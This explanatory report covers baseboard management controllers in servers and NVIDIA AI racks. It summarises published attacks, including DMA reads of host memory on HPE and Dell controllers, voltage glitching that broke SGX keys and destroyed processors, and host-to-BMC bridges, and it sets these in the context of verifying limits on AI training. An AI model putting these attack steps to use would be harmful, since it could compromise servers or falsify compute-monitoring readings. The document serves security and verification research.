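# Baseboard management controllers as vendor channels in AI servers

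## What is a baseboard management controller?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard, or baseboard, that lets administrators manage the server remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the server's operating system and firmware, even after the system has shut down. The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2023), calls them common components of server-class computers. The server's main processors, memory, accelerators and operating system are together called the host.

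When a server's operating system crashes, every remote login that runs through it stops working. Without a BMC, somebody then has to take a keyboard and a screen to the data centre, which may be several hundred kilometres away. ServeTheHome, a publication that reviews servers, ranks remote management among the most important data centre innovations of the past 20 years because it spares people that trip.

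With a BMC, the administrator logs in to the controller through a web browser instead. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller*, the December 2025 manual for the US server maker's recent boards, describes what the administrator can do from there. The dashboard shows temperatures, fan speeds, a graph of power draw and a log of recent faults (measurements a machine reports about itself are called telemetry). A remote console shows the host's screen in the browser and sends keystrokes to the host as if from a plugged-in keyboard. If the host has frozen, the administrator can shut it down gracefully, cut its power or restart it. If it no longer starts from its own disk, it can boot from a disc image elsewhere on the network, which stands in for a USB drive. If the fault is in the host's start-up firmware, the administrator can send a new version to the BMC, which installs it in three to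 five minutes.

In his August 2026 conference talk *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore stresses that a single BMC login gives access to the keyboard, the boot media and the power switch. That login is separate from the host's own accounts. AI servers work the same way. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows a similar BMC dashboard on the company's DGX H100, a server with eight AI processors.

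### Parts and standby power

A BMC is usually a single chip with an ARM processor, the type found in phones, connected to memory and storage. Supermicro's current boards use the AST2600, a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a one-gigabit network connection. The chip also contains the server's basic graphics adapter, so it can send the host's screen over the network.

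The controller's software is stored on its own flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. *PMFault* (2023), a study of attacks through server management interfaces, found five partitions in the BMC's flash on an older Supermicro board, one of which held a complete Linux operating system. Linux is common on BMCs, but HPE's iLO 4 runs INTEGRITY, a commercial system for embedded devices. In either case, the BMC keeps its own list of users and passwords, and security software on the host does not run on it. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks does not change the controller.

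The BMC, its memory and its flash also run on a small auxiliary circuit, which the power supply unit feeds as soon as someone plugs the server in. The main circuits stay off until the server is switched on, so the BMC boots first and answers on the network before the host has run any instructions. It keeps running when the host shuts down or restarts. The IPMI specification, published by Intel and its partners, defines a "hard reset" of the system as one that leaves the BMC running. Only cutting the mains power stops it. Supermicro's boards have a menu option that does this remotely, interrupting the mains supply for 10 to 20 seconds, after which the BMC restarts as well.

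A monitoring program on the host therefore starts after the BMC and stops before it. No host software is running to record what the BMC does between the host's sessions.

### The network port and the two protocols

An administrator can get data about a server either in-band, through the operating system, or out-of-band, directly from the BMC, according to Microsoft's *Remote Hardware Management*. Out-of-band management needs a network path, which server boards provide in one of two ways.

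A BMC with a dedicated port has its own socket, cable and switch port. The operator can put all such BMCs on a separate management network with strict rules about who may connect.

With a shared port, the BMC uses no socket of its own. It sends its traffic over a side link to the host's network card, which uses hardware addresses and network tags to sort incoming packets between the BMC and the host. One cable carries traffic for both, and any access rules written for the server also apply to the BMC. Many boards support both dedicated and shared ports. Thomas-Krenn's *Remote management Supermicro X12 and H12 Motherboards* also describes a "failover" setting, in which the BMC uses the dedicated port if it finds a live cable there and otherwise uses the host's port, so pulling out the management cable does not disconnect it. Moore adds that a sufficiently privileged user can switch modes with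 a command to the BMC, so the wiring diagram on file may not match what the server does.

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface, or IPMI, is the older of the two standard protocols for giving commands to a BMC. Intel (1998) announced it jointly with Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell, so that one set of management tools could read sensors and fault records on servers from different makers. Version 1.5, in 2001, added management over a network. An IPMI command is a few bytes long and consists of a number for the command group, a number for the command itself, and any data. The standard reserves number ranges for makers' own additions, and makers have used them freely. Moore's inventory of commands that reach the host, from reading its crash records to changing its firmware settings, lists 1,294 distinct commands across 19 vendors. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020),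 the four companies announced that they planned no further updates and pointed users to newer interfaces. But when Moore probed 130,448 management devices on companies' internal networks in 2026, 72,996 still responded to IPMI requests.

Redfish, the newer protocol, dates from 2015 and comes from DMTF, an industry standards body. InfoQ's *Redfish* (2015) explains that each component of the server is a resource with its own address, which a program reads or changes with the same operations that web browsers use. The replies are structured text that a person can also read. In Data Center Knowledge's *New DMTF Server Management Standard Supports JSON, REST APIs*, DMTF's president, Jeff Hilland, said that every vendor that adopted IPMI had ended up adding proprietary extensions. Redfish was supposed to replace these vendor-specific versions, but it also allows makers to add extensions. DMTF now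 says Redfish can manage GPUs, power and cooling equipment and AI data centres, though BTW Media points out that products do not necessarily implement every published data model. Most current BMCs support both protocols.

### Who makes the controller and its software

Four parties are involved in supplying and using a BMC. A chip designer, most often ASPEED, supplies the controller chip, and a firmware author writes its software. The server maker puts the chip on a board, adapts the firmware and sells the machine under its own brand. The operator buys and runs the machine. Sometimes one company has two of these roles, as with Dell and HPE, which write the firmware for their own servers.

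| Firmware | Who writes it | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MegaRAC | AMI (American Megatrends) | Servers from many makers, often under the maker's own product name |
| OpenBMC | An open-source project | Adapted versions at Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and large cloud companies |
| iLO | HPE | HPE servers |
| iDRAC | Dell | Dell servers |
| XCC | Lenovo | Lenovo servers |
| iBMC | Huawei | Huawei servers |

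The operator often does not know who wrote the BMC software, and the server's brand is a poor guide. NVIDIA's security team examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres, using an image taken off a device without access to the source code, and found 18 vulnerabilities. The firmware was AMI's, so NVIDIA had to report the flaws to AMI, which had to prepare patches and coordinate with its other customers. A mistake by one firmware author can therefore appear in servers from competing brands, and each brand has to pass the fix on to its own buyers.

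### Firmware, signatures and trust

Firmware is software stored in a chip on the board. Host firmware (the BIOS, or its successor UEFI) starts the host, and BMC firmware runs the controller. Reflashing a device means overwriting the firmware in its flash chip. Many BMCs can reflash the host firmware as well as their own.

Direct memory access, or DMA, means reading or writing the host's memory without involving its processor or operating system. Network cards and AI accelerators routinely do this for speed, and some BMCs can do it too. A piece of host hardware called the IOMMU can limit which parts of memory each device can access.

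Whoever can write a device's firmware controls the device, so publishers sign their firmware images. The publisher signs each image with a secret key, and the device uses the matching public key to check the signature before accepting the image. Secure boot repeats this check every time the machine starts, with each stage of the start-up verifying the signature of the next before running it. Nothing earlier can check the first component, called the root of trust, so everybody has to assume it behaves correctly. It may be a small piece of unchangeable code inside the main chip, or a separate security chip. Supermicro lists a hardware root of trust only for its boards with the AST2600.

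Secure boot protects the machine but doesn't provide information to anyone else. Attestation does, through a signed report from a device listing the firmware it has loaded, which someone elsewhere can compare with a list of approved versions. Supermicro's manual describes two ways for customers to use attestation, one of them through Supermicro's website.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the image and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the image is harmless, so it gives little assurance to a customer who doubts the key holder.

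### Flaws, implants and vendor powers

Discussions of BMC security tend to conflate firmware bugs, malicious code planted in the firmware, and powers the maker holds by design. These differ in who can use them and what would remove them.

A flaw is a mistake that anyone who finds it may exploit. In June 2025, CISA listed a BMC vulnerability for the first time in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. This flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in AMI's MegaRAC firmware and let an outsider bypass the Redfish login. It could exist without AMI intending it, and it gave AMI no advantage over anyone else. A patch removes a flaw if the operator installs it.

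An implant is malicious code that someone has put into a device's firmware so that it survives a reinstallation of the operating system. In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz described one called iLOBleed, which infected the iLO 4 controllers of HPE servers and could wipe the host's disks on command. When administrators upgraded the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and remained in place. An attacker needs a way to install an implant, such as a flaw, a stolen password or brief physical access to the hardware, but closing that route afterwards does not remove the implant. The operator has to find it and overwrite or replace the flash chip.

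A vendor power is built into the product, so using it requires no mistake or break-in. For example, when a Dell server starts, its BMC presents virtual disks to the host firmware, and the host runs code from them before its operating system loads. Dell documents this mechanism and uses it for its maintenance tools. The signing key is a more general example, since its holder can produce new firmware that the device will accept as genuine. Patches don't remove these powers, because the product is working as its maker intended. Attackers can gain them too. Moore notes that an attacker who takes over the controller can also use the Dell mechanism.

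In practice, an accidental flaw can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate back door. Moore found an undocumented default key, similar to a factory password, that gives full remote control of the device. A careless engineer might have left it there, or someone might have wanted a back door, and the firmware would look the same either way. A broader term, vendor channel, is therefore useful for any means by which the maker of hardware or firmware can reach or change a device after selling it. This includes documented update services as well as flaws that the maker knows about but doesn't disclose.

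Most companies accept this because they trust their supplier, or at least trust it more than they trust outsiders. The parties to an international agreement on AI may not have that trust. If two rival states agreed to limit the training of large AI models, an operator in one state would run the servers, and a verifier acting for the other state or an international body would check that the operator kept to the limits, perhaps by monitoring the servers' power draw and processor activity. The server maker, a third party, would have written or commissioned the BMC firmware and might hold its signing key. If the maker is in the verifier's country, the operator may fear that it could spy on the servers or switch them off. If it is in the operator's country, the verifier may fear that it could help the operator falsify the readings.

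## What can the controller do to the server it manages?

The wiring between the BMC and the host determines how justified these fears are. A BMC needs only a connection to the power circuit to switch a server off, but it needs a path into the host's firmware, memory or chips to copy data from a training run or change what the processors compute. Server boards contain several such paths, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Makers sell some of them as features, and researchers have used others on real machines. The published experiments did not reach GPU memory, which holds the model during training.

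| Route from BMC to host | What it gives | Evidence | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host firmware flash | New start-up code or settings | Product feature, also misused in an experiment | Signature checks; needs a restart |
| Remote console and virtual boot media | Keyboard, screen, and a start from a chosen disc image | Product feature | Host passwords; booting needs a restart |
| Pre-boot volumes (Dell) | Code that the host runs before its operating system | Product feature; misuse inferred | Needs a restart |
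| DMA | Reading and changing host memory | Experiments on HPE and Dell; unfinished on ASPEED-based boards | Bus-master status; the IOMMU |
| Processor sideband buses | Processor state, power and speed limits | Product feature | Registers the processor exposes |
| Voltage and component buses | Wrong results, crashes, a destroyed processor | Experiments, mostly on Supermicro X11 boards | Board wiring; command filters |
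| Any route to GPU memory | Model weights and training data | Inferred only | Unknown |

### Host firmware and boot media

Administrators can repair a host's firmware through the BMC's connection to the host's flash chip, and anyone who controls the BMC can use that connection for other purposes. In tests during its study of AMI's firmware, NVIDIA's security team wrote to the flash chip, changed the host's stored settings and turned off secure boot.

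A host can refuse altered start-up code if a root of trust outside the flash chip checks the code's signature first. The settings are harder to protect because firmware has to change them in normal use, so the signature on the code usually doesn't cover them. NVIDIA's team needed to change only the settings. Changes to the code or the settings take effect when the host next starts.

Someone with a BMC login can use virtual boot media and the remote console without exploiting a flaw. They can restart the host from their own disc image and read any disk that the operator has not encrypted, while the host's usual operating system and its security software stay off. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, gained access to both features on HPE's iLO 4 without a password, by using a flaw in its web server to create an administrator account. An operator would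 probably notice the restart, because it interrupts whatever the server was computing. Using the console alone doesn't need a restart, but a locked operating system still requires a password.

Dell's BMC presents virtual disks, called pre-boot volumes, at start-up. They are less conspicuous because they are part of every normal start. Moore's slides show them numbered up to 28. The host runs their code with high privileges, so the BMC chooses some of the first code that the host runs.

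Dell's firmware also lists six commands for managing these volumes, including one that recreates a volume, at the User privilege level. Ordinary accounts have at least this level, and reading a temperature sensor requires the same level. Moore cautions that such listings show what the firmware registers, and that a separate test is needed to find out what a device enforces. His evidence for the whole route is vendor documentation. He infers from the design, fairly directly, that a hijacked BMC could supply malicious code this way.

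### Host memory

Direct memory access (DMA) can read and write a running server's memory without interrupting the server, requiring a password or leaving a trace visible to the host's operating system. That memory may contain disk encryption keys, login secrets and whatever data programs are using, and writing to it can change the operating system itself.

The best-documented case is again iLO 4, which HPE built into two generations of its ProLiant servers and replaced in mid-2017. The chip connects directly to PCI Express, the bus that also connects network cards and AI accelerators. Périgaud and colleagues noticed that HPE's firmware fetched hardware error records from the host's memory, and traced how it did so. The BMC accesses host memory through a window that covers 16 MB at a time, and a register sets which part of the memory the window covers. They found that they could read and write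 almost any address by changing the register to move the window.

They then used this access to take over a server running up-to-date Linux. They copied the memory that held the kernel (the core of the operating system), overwrote functions Linux was not using with their own code, and redirected the kernel to run it. Together with the web server flaw, this gave them a complete path from the network to the host's kernel.

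Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes a more general version, which connects a modified iLO 4 to PCILeech, an existing tool for reading and changing the memory of running computers. PCILeech took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to find the Linux kernel in the host's memory and insert a module into it, without being given the kernel's location. Copying memory was slow, at about 1 MB per second. At that rate a terabyte would take more than 11 days, so the method suits searching for keys much better than copying everything. The modified firmware's use of web requests caused part of the delay, and Synacktiv expected a better implementation to be faster.

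In 2019 the same researchers, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues, used the technique to undo part of a malware attack, which they described in *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, restarts a computer, encrypts the index of files on its disk and then displays a ransom demand. The researchers deliberately infected an HPE server running Windows 10. The encryption key was still in memory while the demand was on the screen, because the malware's last restart did not clear the memory. They read the key through the BMC in about 0.3 seconds, then altered the waiting malware to use the key. When they pressed Enter, it decrypted the index. Files that NotPetya had encrypted earlier, while Windows was still running, remained encrypted.

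In this laboratory test, the researchers had already installed their own firmware on the BMC. The test shows that a BMC can extract a specific secret from a host that its owner can no longer use, and can change what the host does next. It doesn't show that an administrator could rescue every locked server this way.

Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller’s Kind Approach to the RAM*, argued that the memory channels were not specific to HPE, so code running on another maker's BMC should have similar access. Iooss, who worked at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, tested this on Dell's iDRAC. According to Moore, Iooss read host memory from the Dell controller, with the same reach as on iLO 4.

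#### ASPEED-based boards

The results from HPE and Dell don't transfer directly to boards with ASPEED chips. A PCI Express device can start its own memory transfers only if it is a bus master, a status the host normally grants. HPE's controller already has this status. According to Moore, an attacker who already runs code on the BMC of a Supermicro board with an ASPEED chip must switch off protections in the chip, then make the BMC a bus master, and then restart the host.

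The controller's access to host memory depends on the chip. According to the Moore slides for a second talk that week, the older AST2400 and AST2500 can make themselves bus masters but reach only the first 4 GiB of host memory. In an AI server with a terabyte of memory, a modest amount for such a machine, that is less than half a percent of the total. On the newer AST2600, becoming a bus master is difficult and may require the BMC to present itself as a different kind of device. The AST2600 has another link to the host that can write to addresses throughout memory but cannot read them. An attacker could use that link to plant code or corrupt data, but would need another way to get information out.

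The IOMMU may block DMA on all of these chips if the host has switched it on. This protection is incomplete, partly because some virtual-machine software gives the BMC access to guest memory. The IOMMU also depends on host firmware settings, so a BMC that can rewrite them might turn the protection off before using DMA. Moore lists this among the approaches he was pursuing. In August 2026 he called host memory access "proven" on iLO 4 and work in progress on ASPEED chips, though he thought it was very close on Supermicro's boards. The ASPEED work is more relevant here because AI servers often use those chips.

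### Processor sideband buses

Modern processors have small side connections through which the BMC can read temperatures and diagnose faults without involving the operating system. Intel's is called PECI and AMD's is APML. These connections are product features that makers use to control fans and investigate crashes. Some vendor documentation describes reading the processor's registers even while the host is off.

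The controller can also use these connections to change how the server runs. Moore found that six vendors ship a family of AMD commands, twelve of which read from the processor and seven of which write to it. The write commands can lower the processor's power limit, cap its speed and slow down its memory. The BMC firmware passes the requested values to the processor without filtering them, and again registers the commands at User level. Someone with only a User-level BMC account might therefore be able to slow a training run without the operator finding the cause in the host's software.

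On Intel systems, some makers offer raw access to PECI, which reaches the processor's configuration registers. The processor limits what an attacker gains by exposing only certain registers over this sideband connection. In Moore's list for the AMD commands, those registers cover power, temperature, speed and hardware errors, but not the contents of host memory.

### Voltage and component buses

BMCs also share simpler buses with other parts on the board, such as I2C, a two-wire bus that links them to memory modules, power supplies and expansion cards. Moore examined firmware from 19 vendors and found that 17 of them included commands that can address arbitrary devices on the I2C bus.

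*PMFault*, by Zitai Chen and David Oswald, shows how a BMC can affect a server's computation by changing the processor's voltage. Their main test machine was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an AST2400 and an Intel Xeon processor. A regulator on the board supplies the processor's voltage, and by default it was on a bus that the BMC could reach. The processor could reach the regulator too, but when it tried to change its own voltage, it stalled and could not change it back. The BMC could do both because it runs on a different chip.

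Chen and Oswald used the BMC to attack SGX, an Intel technology that protects a program inside an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. They lowered the processor's voltage while a program in the enclave was producing digital signatures with an RSA key, which made the processor miscalculate. With some kinds of RSA calculation, a single faulty signature lets an attacker work out the secret key. They made 253 attempts over about nine hours, causing errors in 194 and recovering the key in 66 (26%).

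Raising the voltage was cruder. The processor's specification allows at most 1.52 volts, and the researchers applied about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond. Doing this twice destroyed the processor within seconds. They repeated the experiment on a second, identical processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost.

The researchers also crashed two other Supermicro boards, the X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F, by lowering the voltage. The owner of those machines did not allow destructive tests. They concluded that the whole X11 generation was probably affected. On an ASRock board, they couldn't control the voltage precisely, but they could turn the regulator off. An administrator then had to disconnect the power by hand to get the server back.

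A newer Supermicro board, the X12DPi-NT6, resisted the attack. Its BMC checks signatures on firmware updates and filters the commands it passes to the power bus, and its processor has no connection to the voltage regulator. Chen and Oswald warned that unknown flaws in the BMC's software might still allow the attack, and argued that regulators should have a voltage limit that software cannot change.

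SGX includes attestation, which lets a remote party check what is running in an enclave. The attestation report doesn't cover the BMC's firmware or the wiring between the BMC and the voltage regulator, so the remote party could receive a valid report while somebody was using the BMC to disturb the enclave's calculations. The experiment is old in hardware terms, but any attestation that describes only the main processor has the same gap.

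### GPU memory

None of this experimental work shows a BMC reading or changing a GPU's memory. In Moore's slides, the GPU appears only as a component on the platform management bus, alongside the network card and power supply. The BMC uses this bus to query each component for its description. According to the slides, the bus has no authentication, which makes forged messages a concern. However, sending a management message is not the same as having access to the GPU's working memory.

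A BMC could plausibly reach GPU data indirectly. If it can place code in the host's kernel, as on iLO 4, that code could use the host's own software to copy data to and from the GPU. Model weights also often pass through host memory when a program loads or saves them, so an attacker might find them there. A BMC with bus-master status might also be able to address the GPU over PCI Express without going through host memory, depending on the board's switches, the IOMMU and the GPU's own protections. These are inferences from how servers work, and the evidence does not show that BMCs can steal model weights from GPUs.

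Chen and Oswald found that a card plugged into their test board could join the same I2C bus as the voltage regulator, so a graphics card with malicious firmware might also be able to mount the voltage attack. On that board, the link between cards and the bus is disconnected by default, and someone has to set a jumper (a small removable connector) to enable it. Chen and Oswald did not try the attack from a card.

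### From the host to the BMC

The host can also access the BMC, often with less effort. Both IPMI and the makers' own tools have an in-band channel, through which software on the host sends commands to the BMC. This channel is meant to let administrators configure a BMC without knowing its network address or password. Most such channels require only root access (full administrative rights) on the host.

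When a command arrives over the network, OpenBMC links it to a user and that user's privileges. The in-band channel, which the host uses, has no login session, so OpenBMC gives its commands administrator rights. A host program can then create BMC accounts, change passwords or start a firmware update. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts the permitted commands, but the operator or server maker has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the administrator choose the channel's privilege level.

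HPE has its own version, and Moore describes the automatic login as a feature that HPE ships. Périgaud and colleagues used it on iLO 4 to add administrators from the host and to read the BMC's factory settings, including the default password. In some of their attacks, Chen and Oswald also started from the host, with root access but no BMC password. They sent voltage commands to the BMC through the in-band channel, and the BMC passed them to the regulator that supplied the host.

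Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), disclosed in January 2019, was worse because it bypassed the BMC's software. The AST2400 and AST2500 contain four hardware bridges between the host and the BMC's internal memory, including one through the graphics adapter and another through the DMA engine. The bridges are on by default, and the BMC firmware has to turn them off. Where it didn't, anyone with root access on the host could read or write any address in the BMC's memory without logging in to the BMC or using the management network. Those addresses included the BMC's running Linux system and the controls for its flash chip.

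Firmware can fix Pantsdown, but Moore notes that affected products continued to ship for years. In the slides for his second talk, he adds the AST2600 to the list of chips that ship with the bridges enabled, and warns that an attacker may be able to clear the protective settings later.

A separate management network does not protect the BMC from an attack through the host. Companies that rent out whole servers are familiar with this problem, since a customer with root access could make changes to the BMC that remain for the next customer. Moore reports that such providers disable the in-band channel. In a monitoring agreement, the operator has root access to its own hosts, so a verifier relying on the BMC's readings would have to consider what the operator could do to the BMC through the host, as well as what the server maker could do through its firmware.

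### How much of this comes built in?

Moore's inventory of vendor commands that reach the host gives some idea of how much access makers deliberately provide. He sorts its 1,498 entries, from 34 product generations, into four tiers.

| Tier | What the commands reach | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Host chips and firmware: processor registers, host memory, the BIOS flash chip | 252 |
| 2 | Host firmware settings and boot control, including BIOS passwords and boot order | 405 |
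| 3 | Information about the host's state, such as crash dumps and memory-module data | 381 |
| 4 | Input, output and power: consoles, virtual media, restarts | 460 |

About one entry in six is in the first tier. The total of 1,498 measures the size of the interface, not the number of ways to break into a server. Some entries are the same command in different products, and many do what an administrator would expect. Most entries in the third tier only read information.

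The access rights are more worrying than the total. Moore found that on 19 of 22 product entries, the firmware registers the host's serial console, a text connection to the host, as requiring only the lowest account level. Changing the host's power state usually requires Operator level, which is still below administrator. As before, these are registered privileges, which may differ from the ones the firmware enforces.

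### How hard is it to get from the network to the host?

An outsider usually starts without a BMC account, so Moore breaks the attack into five steps. The attacker opens a session without a valid login, turns a weak account into an administrator, gains full control of the BMC's operating system, installs altered BMC firmware, and takes over the host. Moore applies these steps to HPE's iLO 4, Supermicro's X11, H13 and X14 boards, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, H3C's HDM3 and Dell's iDRAC 10. He rates each step as demonstrated, partly demonstrated, provided by the platform, or not established.

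For the first step, TechSpot's report on the talk lists flaws in the IPMI login procedure of HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC, and in the OpenBMC-based products of H3C and NVIDIA. For the second step, Moore describes a flaw on Supermicro boards that gives an ordinary account administrator privileges.

There is also good evidence that an attacker can control the BMC's operating system on some products. On iLO 4, Moore ran code on physical hardware without logging in, which skips the first two steps. On Supermicro boards, an administrator can restore a doctored backup of the BMC's configuration, and the BMC then runs the attacker's code each time it starts. Moore says he proved this kind of attack across about four generations.

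TechSpot reports weaknesses in the firmware or configuration checks of Supermicro, H3C and Dell. The published evidence that altered firmware can be installed is stronger for iLO 4, on which Périgaud and colleagues installed modified firmware in 2018. Implants such as iLOBleed depend on installing modified firmware.

The products differ most in what an attacker who controls the BMC can do to the host. On iLO 4, the BMC's memory access makes moving from the BMC to the host straightforward, and Moore still called this step trivial in 2026. His memory attack on Supermicro's ASPEED-based boards was unfinished, but an attacker could already use virtual media to control how the host boots. BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processors and BMC. Security researcher Stas Lyakhov has presented a DMA attack from the card against its host, but he launched it from the card's main processor, so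 it is little evidence of what the card's BMC can do.

Moore sums up the chain as "firmware is tough, host more-so", but his practical tests support that assessment only for a limited set of machines. He used nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors, and examined other firmware in software emulators. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, which Moore runs, also withholds technical details until the affected makers have had time to respond. The older iLO 4 work is easier to check because its authors released their tools.

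The attack chain is harder for an outsider than for a server maker that writes and signs the BMC firmware, because the maker doesn't need to steal a login or defeat a signature check. If the maker can get an update installed, it starts at the last step, which Dell's pre-boot volumes already provide.

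## Which management controllers does an AI training server contain?

A conventional server has one BMC, but an AI training system has several such controllers because its GPU boards, network cards, switches and power shelves have their own management electronics.

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a useful example because NVIDIA publishes detailed lists of the system's firmware. It is a rack of 72 GPUs that can work together on one training run. The GPUs sit in compute trays, which are servers with four GPUs each. Switch trays connect the GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, and power shelves supply electricity. NVIDIA sells its own complete systems as DGX. HGX is its name for the GPU boards, which other companies also build into their servers.

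### The controllers in one rack

NVIDIA's *Overview* of firmware updates for GB200 and GB300 racks lists packages for two controllers in each compute tray. The host BMC manages the whole tray and is the one administrators log in to. The HGX management controller (HMC) manages the GPUs and the components around them.

The tray also holds a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The card has its own BMC, which reads the card's sensors, can restart it, and accepts IPMI and Redfish commands. Each switch tray also has a BMC. According to NVIDIA, this BMC has its own network socket and is separate from the switch's operating system, a separation that some cloud companies require.

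| Location | Controller | Who publishes the firmware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute tray | Host BMC | NVIDIA, which also signs it |
| Compute tray, GPU side | HMC | NVIDIA, which also signs it |
| BlueField-3 card | The card's own BMC | NVIDIA |
| Switch tray | Switch BMC | NVIDIA, which also signs it |
| Power shelf | Power-shelf controller | NVIDIA distributes it; author not named |
| Cooling equipment | Depends on the supplier | Not in NVIDIA's list |

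The evidence for the signatures is in the December 2025 release notes, where NVIDIA (2025) labels the packages for the host BMC, HMC and switch BMC "prod-signed". The release also contains certificates, along with files of expected firmware values that customers can use for attestation. The power-shelf files have no such label, but you can't tell from a file name whether firmware is signed. The rack also needs liquid cooling, and an operator would have to ask the cooling supplier who writes and signs the pump firmware.

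The table describes NVIDIA's own version of the rack. NVIDIA notes that the compute-tray packages for its DGX clusters differ from those for the reference design, which other makers use. The host BMC's firmware in another maker's rack may therefore come from a company other than NVIDIA.

Many smaller parts also run firmware. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* shows 33 entries in the firmware inventory of a single GB200 tray, including four GPUs, four ConnectX-7 network chips and six external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that protect the BMC, the HMC, the processors and other components. Other entries are programmable logic chips, which handle jobs such as switching on the power in the right order. According to OpenBMC's code history, the BMC also collects temperatures from another small controller, the System Management Agent. None of these parts is a full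 management computer, but an operator who wants to know what software the tray runs has to account for all of them.

### How a GPU reading gets to an administrator

An administrator can read a GPU's temperature or power draw without involving the host's operating system. The reading passes through these steps:

1. The GPU measures its own temperature and power, and its internal firmware stores the values.
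2. A management controller asks the GPU for a value over a management bus, and the GPU replies. On boards with an HMC, this is normally the HMC's job.
3. The controller decodes the reply and records it as a named sensor with a unit, such as watts or degrees.
4. The host BMC publishes the reading through its Redfish service.
5. The administrator's monitoring program logs in to the host BMC over the management network and collects the reading.

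Part of the software for the second and third steps is public because NVIDIA's engineers have contributed it to the OpenBMC project. OpenBMC's history shows that they added GPU temperature readings in April 2025 and tested them on a GB200 system. By January 2026, OpenBMC could also collect a GPU's power, energy use, voltage, default boost clock speed and driver version. For ConnectX network cards, it could count the bytes sent and received on each port. These measurements could help someone on the management network estimate how heavily a machine is being used and how much data it exchanges with other machines, without access to the host.

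NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* documents the last two steps for the DGX B300, a newer server with eight GPUs. The host BMC provides one report of the GPU tray's readings and another of the rest of the server's sensors, so an administrator needs only a login to the host BMC to see both.

Processors can report in much the same way. *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers* (El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis) describes a prototype, run on simulated hardware, in which one small control processor inside an Arm chip gathers the readings and another passes them to the BMC. The BMC forwards them to a database, and a dashboard graphs them for a whole data centre.

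In this design, the operating system can receive the same data by a separate path. An administrator could compare the two copies, and a difference would suggest that something had altered one of them. Matching copies could still be wrong, since both come from the same firmware inside the chip. The BMC is also meant to forward large batches of measurements unchanged, but this depends on its firmware behaving as intended.

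### How new firmware gets to a GPU

GPU firmware also travels through the management side. On a GB200 tray, the update works as follows:

1. The administrator downloads a signed package from NVIDIA and copies it to the computer that manages the cluster. One example is 114 MiB and contains new firmware for the GPUs, the processors and the HMC.
2. The management software logs in to the tray's host BMC and does a dry run, comparing the installed versions with those in the package.
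3. The software uploads the package to the host BMC over Redfish, naming the tray's HGX side as the target.
4. The management controllers write the new firmware to the components. In NVIDIA's example, all four GPUs are updating at the same time.
5. The new versions remain pending until the administrator turns the host off and briefly cuts the standby power as well. The BMC can do this itself on command, and then disappears from the network for several minutes.
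6. The administrator turns the tray back on and checks the versions again.

Updating the GPUs with NVIDIA's stand-alone tool is the one exception to the independence from the operating system. The package still arrives through the BMC, but NVIDIA instructs administrators to have the host fully started, with its operating system running, before the update.

The host BMC and the HGX side need separate updates, with a power cut in between, because the BMC doesn't have enough memory to hold both packages. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* describes a single tool that updates a rack's trays in parallel, using one configuration file that lists the trays and their BMC logins. Whoever controls that tool and those logins can change the firmware in a whole rack at once.

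On the DGX B300, the administrator likewise sends firmware for any part of the GPU tray to a single target, called HGX_0. Components on the motherboard side, including the BMC, the BIOS, their two security chips and twelve power supplies, have individual targets. By default, the system installs only newer versions, but an administrator can override this. An administrator can also run the update tool on the host, over an internal network link to the BMC, but still needs a BMC username and password.

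The host BMC is therefore a gateway to firmware that it does not run. Someone who controls the BMC could block an update or report a false version number. To install altered GPU firmware, they would also have to get past NVIDIA's signature check, and a server maker can't sign the firmware without NVIDIA's key.

### What the buses carry and what they check

The controllers mostly communicate through two standards from DMTF, the organization that also publishes Redfish. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) specifies how to get a message from one component to another, and it can run over several kinds of wiring, including I2C, PCI Express and USB. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) specifies what some of those messages mean, with formats for sensor readings, file transfers and firmware updates.

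NVIDIA adds its own message types on top of MCTP. Google hosts a copy of a test tool for these messages, and its *Overview of nsmtool* lists their categories as discovery, telemetry, diagnostics and configuration. The same channel can therefore carry both temperature readings and commands that change settings. AMI sells a BMC firmware add-on that can use such functions to limit a GPU's power or disable the GPU while the system is running, on boards with or without an HMC (AMI, 2024). Either action could slow or stop a training run without access to the GPU's memory.

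The management bus lacks authentication because MCTP, in Moore's analysis, requires only that a sender be on the bus. A counterfeit part, a second-hand expansion board or a network card with compromised firmware would meet that requirement. When a component sends the BMC a description of itself, the message includes lengths and counts that the BMC uses to read the rest. Moore found BMC software that does not adequately check these numbers, so a malformed message can overrun the memory set aside for it.

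Firmware packages have their own signature, so the signature check works even if the bus isn't trustworthy. But Moore also found that some BMC software mishandles lengths in PLDM firmware packages before it checks the signature. A malicious package with an invalid signature could therefore still attack the software that is supposed to inspect it.

A component that supports a separate standard, SPDM, can prove which device it is and report its firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for open data centre hardware, assigns transport to MCTP and attestation to SPDM in its specification *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces*. SPDM support doesn't automatically protect ordinary sensor messages, so a GPU could pass an attestation check while a controller further along misreports the GPU's power draw.

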